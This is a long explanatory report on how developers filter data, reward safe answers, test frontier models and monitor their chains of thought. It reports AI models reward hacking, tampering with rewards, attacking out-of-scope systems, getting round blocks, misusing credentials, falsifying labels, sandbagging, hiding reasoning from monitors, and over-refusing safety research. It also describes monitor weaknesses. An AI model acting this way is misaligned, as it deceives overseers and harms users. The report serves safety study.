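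It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. The post-training did not include RL, which frontier developers now rely on heavily, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent for hours with access to real systems. A model could learn which answer an AI system is supposed to give without becoming less likely to cheat on a task.

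Still, developers could try the method without restarting base-model training, because adding the documents only during the last 10% of that training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven standard tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues describe this drop as minimal, but it might matter to a company that competes on such scores.

### Why open-weight models need it most

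A company that sells access to a closed model can screen requests with classifiers and block customers who misuse it. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once others run their own copies, and Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July 2026 that guardrails are very difficult to apply to such models. Anyone with a copy can train away its refusals. Teaching the model knowledge that was filtered out of its pretraining data takes far more data and computing power, so filtering is one of the few safeguards that remain after release.

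In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the model card, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI reused existing filters to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

OpenAI then estimated how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The modified versions still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High. OpenAI also examined whether the release would make open models in general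 more dangerous, and found that another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is a better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals. The researchers let the biology version browse the web during training, so the test also covered the main gap in filtering, that a model can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. But the test measured the finished model, which might have stayed below the threshold without a filter, so it cannot show how much the filter contributed.

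Outsiders can rarely settle such questions. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers mention filtering their data, but none says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies keep pretraining details private because of competition and copyright concerns.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models also gets easier to pass as those models improve, whatever the absolute risk. By July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A filter on one company's open model protects few people if anyone can download an equally capable model without a filter for free. Amodei wants mandatory tests for both open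 and closed models, but he accepts that they would only work if China took part.

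## Experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers can filter training data to affect what a model knows, then use post-training to affect what it does with that knowledge. They often start post-training from rules written in ordinary language, such as a ban on helping people build weapons. Training requires examples for the model to imitate or a score for it to increase, so researchers have to translate the rules into one of these forms. The model learns the translated version, including any mistakes in it.

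### From a written rule to a reward

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train its reasoning models o1 and o3, then changed part of the method for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains both versions. For each category of risky request, such as privacy or illicit activity, a specification sets out what makes an answer safe or unsafe. Researchers give a reasoning model a request together with the specification and tell it to consult the specification before answering. They record its chain of thought and its answer, and a second model that can also see the specification filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then fine-tune on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the request, so the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them.

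Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In deliberative alignment, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused or complied, which made the user's apparent intent decisive. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

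For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the content of the answer instead. One grader gives a safety score *s* between 0 (a serious violation) and 1 (full compliance), and another gives a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A refusal can also count as helpful if it gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives. Suppose the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A detailed, dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would get a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview of the subject might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would then favour the overview. But an answer that mildly breaks the policy, with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.7, would get 0.7 and beat the overview. The formula enforces the policy only if the safety grader gives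 low enough scores to violations that matter.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit activity. The test used to be whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe commonly known car theft methods in broad terms.

To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also substantially more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, but those models also differ in architecture and data, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. The helpfulness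 scores cover only safe answers, so a model's unsafe answers don't lower its score.

Needless refusals are the usual side effect of safety training. Under the old approach, policy writers had to either ban whole topics, such as virology, or risk letting dangerous information through. Sometimes the refusals come from the training data rather than the rule. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the problem to an imbalance between datasets meant to make agents safer, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It rebalanced the datasets without adding any training data about safety research.

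Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave. In its risk report, Anthropic counts actions that violate the constitution as a danger whether or not the model intends harm. A grader that scores single answers is not enough to apply such a broad document to an agent. When employees first tried Mythos Preview, it sometimes gave itself extra access or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic responded with new RL environments, which are simulated tasks with their own graders, that provoke and penalise this conduct. In some, the model takes over after the misconduct has already happened and learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse. None of the environments rewards the model for finishing the task, because that could have taught it to misbehave more covertly.

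### How cheating on tasks spreads

A model can also learn to satisfy the grader without fulfilling the purpose of the rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their code, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. This is a nuisance for customers who want working software, but safety researchers worry more that a model rewarded for cheating may start to misbehave in other ways.

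In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in RL can lead to broader misalignment, using environments from the company's own production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the same question at Britain's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and published their code, data and models. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment scores clearly rose around the time that models began to cheat, and did not rise in training runs where the model never cheated.

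Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with a much more capable model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used large-scale RL to train an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked computer systems outside the permitted scope, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

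Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. That makes it less alarming than a model with long-term plans of its own, but also very hard to catch. The researchers say normal alignment tests would give little indication that anything was wrong.

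Some of the simulations copied real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind them. The experiment shows that exploitable environments can produce such conduct. It can't show that they did so at OpenAI, because OpenAI's training data and environments are different and the researchers selected all 80 of their environments for their flaws. Ordinary training provides some related evidence. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that partly trained versions of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without any special prompting.

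One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. The model may still learn to cheat, but developers hope it will learn to do so only with permission and won't become generally willing to break rules. In the experiments described in *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with such prompts had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never cheated.

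The same researchers tried to teach the permission through synthetic documents instead. The model then expressed the belief that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but this did not stop the misalignment from spreading. The result is a reason for caution about Tice and colleagues' encouraging results with documents about well-behaved AI, since such documents may influence a model less once it is rewarded for cheating.

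### Training environments as part of the safety work

If cheating can spread, a badly written test in a coding exercise is a safety problem as well as a technical one. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for exploitable graders and for rewards that conflict with the instructions. It also looks for environments where gaining power or resources would help the model score well, and it found none of concern for Mythos Preview. The first check led to many repairs but missed some faulty environments, and Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on them before noticing.

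A second check monitors the model's behaviour during RL. Anthropic tested this monitor on a varied set of known reward hacks, and it flagged about 90% of them often enough for staff to treat them as severe. It was unreliable at detecting when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also missed one hack because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. A company that uses both safeguards therefore has to make sure the prompt doesn't cause the monitor to miss hacks.

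The monitor was much weaker against a model that could repeatedly revise its behaviour in response to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't use the monitor's verdicts as rewards. When the monitor finds a hack, engineers are supposed to repair the environment that allowed it. Penalising the flagged episodes would be easier, but the model might then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

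Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to get harder to eliminate as models become more capable and companies do more RL. They recommend attacking the training environments to find their flaws, monitoring training records, and using inoculation prompts for any reward hacking these steps miss. The people who write tasks and graders do most of this work, and none of it requires a different architecture.

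### Why laboratories avoid grading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought often reveals reward hacking. MIRI cites a study by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. According to Bakker and Anwar, OpenAI researchers found in March 2025 that penalising such reasoning by training against a chain-of-thought monitor can leave a model misbehaving while its reasoning reveals less.

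Because of this finding, OpenAI has a policy of not showing the chain of thought to graders. It compares the chain of thought to a private space where a person can think without punishment for "thought crimes". In its safe-completion training, for example, the two graders receive only the request and the final answer.

Following the policy does not fully protect the reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer can also make reasoning less revealing, and Bakker and Anwar cite research in which this effect carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Fine-tuning can make reasoning less revealing too. Deliberative alignment trains the model to imitate example chains of thought, and Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The habit of leaving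 such content out could therefore pass from one generation to the next without any grader rewarding it.

Companies have also broken the rule by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected environments covered office work, the use of graphical interfaces, and some science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it changed how the models reason. Mythos Preview kept a secret task out of long reasoning about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. But Opus 4.6 had trained with the same error, so the error alone probably does not explain the difference.

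Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeatedly letting graders see its models' reasoning during training. A separate mistake had already exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, and graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable check, such as altering only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes to see whether the reward changes. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk assessment, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

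In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. A new automated system then revealed that OpenAI had made mistakes of its own. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

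Redwood Research staff saw a draft of the analysis and mostly agreed with it. Their *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the analysis removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to change an average score. The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of those and lost reward for it, that would be only 15 episodes in every million, but frontier RL runs are so large that this could be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer puts the chance of some such suppression at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't narrow the estimate much because companies keep the scale of their RL secret.

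Redwood thinks that training against the chain of thought mostly weakens a model's habit of writing down its reasoning, and probably does less to teach it to reason without writing. If so, an architecture that forces long reasoning into text still offers some protection after this mistake, though only for tasks that need long reasoning.

### Training for monitorability without a monitor

Leaving the reasoning alone is cautious, but it gives a developer no way to repair reasoning that has already become uninformative. Bakker and Anwar add a stage of post-training meant to repair it. They reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

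For each prompt the model writes several chains of thought, each with its own output. The reward for one pair is:

r = (1/|o|) × [ln p(o | x, z) − ln((1/n) × Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the prompt, z is the chain of thought, o is the output that followed it and |o| is the output's length in tokens. The sum covers all n chains of thought the model wrote for that prompt. The first term is high if the output was likely after its own chain of thought, and the second is high if it was also likely after the others. On average, the reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the prompt.

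For example, with four chains of thought and a one-token output, the output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is then 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output has the same probability after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning does not help predict the output.

A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code. Bakker and Anwar discourage this by penalising changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, so the model incurs a penalty if it gives old words new meanings. They also ignore differences among the most informative quarter of the chains of thought, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones.

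Researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. One model wrote code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and had learned to hide this from a monitor. Another, a customer-service model, denied that products had defects and had learned from synthetic documents to conceal its reasons.

| Test model | Misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught |
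|---|---|---|
| Coding model, before | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Coding model, after | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Customer-service model, before | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| Customer-service model, after | 24.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that uncaught cheating by the coding model fell from about 85% of its answers to 17%. Much of the improvement came from the model more often producing reasoning that led to correct code, so the method changes the model's behaviour as well as revealing it. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more of the remaining cheating, but its false alarm rate was about 20%, compared with 4% with the penalty.

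In another test, the researchers first trained a model to reason more briefly, as a developer might do to save money. The new training then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the savings, but it recovered only 24% on competition maths. With models that had not been degraded first, the training made two monitors 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting unsafe answers on three benchmarks. On questions of ethical judgement, however, the chains of thought became about twice as long, so the developer would need more computing power, a form of monitorability tax.

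It is not yet clear whether the method would work on a stronger model whose reasoning had degraded naturally, or whether later RL would undo the gains. Informative reasoning also does not guarantee successful monitoring. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, earlier work by the same group, shows that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract or use it. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the norm against grading reasoning. The reward does not depend on whether a chain of thought looks good or bad, but it still puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, so a company with OpenAI's policy would have to make an exception for it.

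Ordinary RL can improve monitorability early in training without rewarding it directly. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. With a broad mix of tasks, g-mean² rose by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps, compared with 0.06 for science tasks alone. Later gains were smaller, and training on maths alone led to a slight loss. A final stage of instruction-following training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64, although the same kind of data might also make a model better at controlling what it writes.

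Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A model might therefore score higher because it mentions hints more reliably, even though its reasoning is no better a guide to how it reached the answer. Monitorability also did not reliably improve with capability, so a developer can't assume that a model with better test results is easier to monitor.

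### Letting AI agents repair models

This work takes many experiments. Anthropic spent several months fixing one problem, blackmail by agents in test scenarios. Automation could speed up such work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that design post-training to reduce one failure at a time and judge their progress by benchmark scores. The agents significantly reduced ten common failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with attempts to bypass safeguards, while largely preserving general ability. The improvements carried over to benchmarks withheld from the agents, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

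The researchers chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could measure success. The result is therefore useful for routine repairs, but it is weak evidence about problems that nobody has yet learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Such research might miss the problems in a model like Hacker-Opus. If standard tests barely distinguish it from an aligned model, an agent trying to improve the model's scores on those tests would find little to fix.

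When Anthropic trains a model to fix a problem, it tries to limit the risk that the fix will improve test scores without solving the problem. It keeps its main monitoring and audits out of the development of the fix. Staff measure progress with a separate, simple test, and train the model on data that resembles neither that test nor the audits. Automated researchers would need the same separation, because they can try far more fixes than a human team and so have far more chances to find one that only improves the scores.

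## Tests before release: what they measure and what follows

After training a model and repairing the faults it knows about, a developer has to decide whether employees can safely use the model and, later, whether to sell it. Both decisions depend largely on tests. For a 2026 frontier model, testing starts while RL is still running and ends shortly before launch. As launch approaches, the developer can change less of the model to fix any faults the tests find.

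### What a bad result can still change

OpenAI evaluates a model and its safeguards together at each stage, from research to internal use to release. The table lists the usual steps, which partly overlap. Its last column is based on the order in which developers build a model. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Step | What testers look for | What a bad result can still change |
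|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints during RL | Misbehaviour, and how easy the model is to monitor | Tasks, graders and data for the rest of the run, or whether the run continues |
| Approval for internal use | Whether the model stays within its authority | Post-training, and the access employees can give the model |
| Tests of dangerous ability | Whether the model crosses a capability threshold | Security, safeguards and who may use the model |
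| Alignment tests | Deception, cheating and overreach in simulated work | Post-training, monitoring or the release date |
| Expert attacks | Ways to get past refusals or hijack an agent | Refusal training and filters |
| Outside evaluation | Faults the developer missed | Mostly safeguards and the release date |
| Release decision | Whether the combined evidence is good enough | Timing, choice of customers, or whether to release at all |

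The last column does not include architecture because pretraining is over by then, but a bad result can still affect how the developer builds later models. When tests showed that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than earlier models, OpenAI began studying whether it could reverse the change in future training runs.

### What followed from Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra had consequences well before launch, because the company's framework requires safeguards at that level even for a model it never releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, restricted access to them, and introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before employees can use it. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available inside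 the company as a coding agent.

OpenAI also isolated its training environments more strictly, using virtual machines and network barriers that cut a whole computing cluster off from the internet. To test the isolation, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. While its large RL run for future versions of Astra was on hold, OpenAI used smaller training runs to gather evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, six days before launching Astra itself.

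Safety work also affected Astra's training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company's alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in RL. This covers almost all of training, but OpenAI does not report how much any one change contributed.

Robustness training teaches a model to resist attacks. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes hostile prompts, and OpenAI trains the model to withstand them. These include jailbreaks, which try to get past the model's refusals, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk.

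A model could learn to resist one attacker without becoming more robust in general. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. In the automated prompt injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed is about 88%. So OpenAI also runs tests that a model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

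### Measuring dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is of little use if testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Reward hacking can therefore make a model's abilities harder to measure, as well as worsen its conduct.

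Testers also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably be unable to catch Astra sandbagging covertly, according to Transformer. A high score is usually better evidence of an ability than a low score is of its absence, because a model can fail on purpose but can't solve a problem beyond its ability without cheating.

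For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model could speed up AI research. The tasks included diagnosing failed experiments from OpenAI's own research, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip and cutting the training time of a small language model. The results put it at the High level for AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI had released at that level.

The biology results were harder to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests for the High level, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognized that it was being tested and held back. Tests can also produce different results because, for example, their questions or instructions differ, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

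### Alignment tests

Capability tests ask what a model can do. An alignment test gives it a chance to do something wrong and records whether it takes the chance. OpenAI published these failure rates for Astra and its predecessor:

| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a risky command | Retrying the command or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
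| An access error or policy notice stands in the way | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has a forbidden shortcut nearby | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks have ambiguous instructions | Causing harm such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |

The first three rows are for the highest reasoning effort. The office figures are for models without OpenAI's standard instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra, so a better prompt removed more than half of Sol's failures without retraining.

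OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra finished training, so Astra could not have learned to pass them specifically. OpenAI wrote the hacking test after the Hugging Face breach. It says it built no matching training environments, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. These results are therefore some evidence that Astra learned general restraint.

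*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the hacking result because Astra may have recognised the test. Both models reasoned about the test. Astra mostly wrote about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also wrote about the forbidden shortcut being a trap, but still attacked it in over half the cases. This is evidence against the idea that suspicion alone leads to good behaviour, but Astra may have had suspicions it did not write down.

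### What 54,000 simulated tasks can show

Tests designed to provoke misconduct can't show how common it is in ordinary work. To estimate that, OpenAI used 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the results of any tools they used. A monitor then rated each turn for severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

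Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the two models were equally likely to receive a flag, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Astra did receive more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

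A more serious problem for the comparison than chance is that OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misconduct but only 45% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra, almost no improvement. Astra also did better on the alignment tests that score a model's actions, so a difference in detection this large is unlikely, but some of the apparent improvement could come from less revealing reasoning.

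The absolute rates also depend on the choice of tasks. In an earlier simulation of employees' coding work, OpenAI found that Sol did something a user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of tasks, nearly twice the later figure. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same tasks than for predicting how many incidents customers will see.

Even a perfect result would leave room for a large number of failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model completed *n* = 54,000 independent tasks without one failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

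(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* = 3/54,000 ≈ 0.0056%

At that rate, 10 million similar tasks would still produce about 560 failures. Astra's actual rate of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks would mean about 6,300 flags in 10 million.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one company's employees may be quite similar. If they came in groups of ten near-copies, there would be only 5,400 independent tests, and the bound would be ten times higher. The bound also applies only to tasks like those tested. OpenAI's simulation replaced a single turn of each conversation, so it provides little evidence about agents that work for days, build on their own earlier mistakes or communicate with one another, as the agents did in the Hugging Face breach.

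### When a model recognises the test

These figures are more useful if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, makes this uncertain. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task.

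On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a study comparing six models' behaviour in a test where a warning or access error blocks the model's progress with comparable episodes from anonymised Codex records. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote that they suspected they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use.

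All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual concern that models will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Success apparently depended on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% of those where they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack and ignored it. OpenAI's *Research and releases* likewise describes the study in terms of how models interpret a test's objective.

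One possible explanation is that training against prompt injection makes models suspicious of legitimate warnings that look like injected text. If so, fixing one safety problem could create another. The study does not establish this explanation, and its authors caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

The finding makes Astra's improvement on the same test harder to interpret. Its failure rate was 19%, compared with 64% for Sol, which could be because it follows warnings more often, is better at inferring what the test is for, or both. Developers want the first kind of improvement, but either would lower the failure rate.

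Other experiments support the usual fear that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher describes removing a model's written thoughts about being in a test, after which covert misbehaviour increased. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic suppressed a model's internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the increase was probably not just a result of disturbing the model.

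In the Astra card, OpenAI looked for signs of evaluation awareness in what the models wrote and found them in 9.6% of Astra's simulated Codex tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. When it excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, and this check would miss that. Anthropic's approach can detect some unwritten suspicion, but it requires access to the model's internals and depends on finding the right signals. OpenAI has since reported that reasoning about monitoring and reward appears to draw on several overlapping processes, so suppressing one signal may leave others active.

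A developer can also make the tests more realistic. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI had Sol pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, and Sol chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. A score of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But models get better at detecting inconsistent tool results and artificial obstacles, so a simulation that works on one generation may fail on the next. Infobae reports that OpenAI also observes models during training and real use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for faults. These audits found models that tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, or fabricated records without telling the user.

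### How much time and access outsiders get

A developer can misjudge its own model and has a commercial interest in seeing it pass. Outside evaluators have no product to sell, but the developer decides when they can start testing and what they can see.

Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.015% on the same assumptions as before. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction, because the test period was short and because Astra, at the highest reasoning setting, expressed awareness of being tested in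 50.6% of samples. Apollo could not compare this figure with Sol's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

Three days is very short by OpenAI's past standards. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for several months before its release, including versions from different stages of training. The comparison is loose, because those testers were experts in many fields who probed for harmful answers, while Apollo's work is more specialised. But developers can still change the training in response to faults found in an early version, whereas three days with a nearly final model leave time for little except delaying the release or adding safeguards.

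OpenAI temporarily asked Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning. According to Exame, AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. AISI could not use another company's model to check for blind spots that OpenAI's models might share.

AISI still found behaviour that OpenAI's tests had not shown. It gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that were not part of the exercise. It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, but real users will sometimes forget to give such clear instructions.

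Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in one, the result would be much less worrying. But AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do.

METR and Redwood Research had much deeper access in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.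 OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

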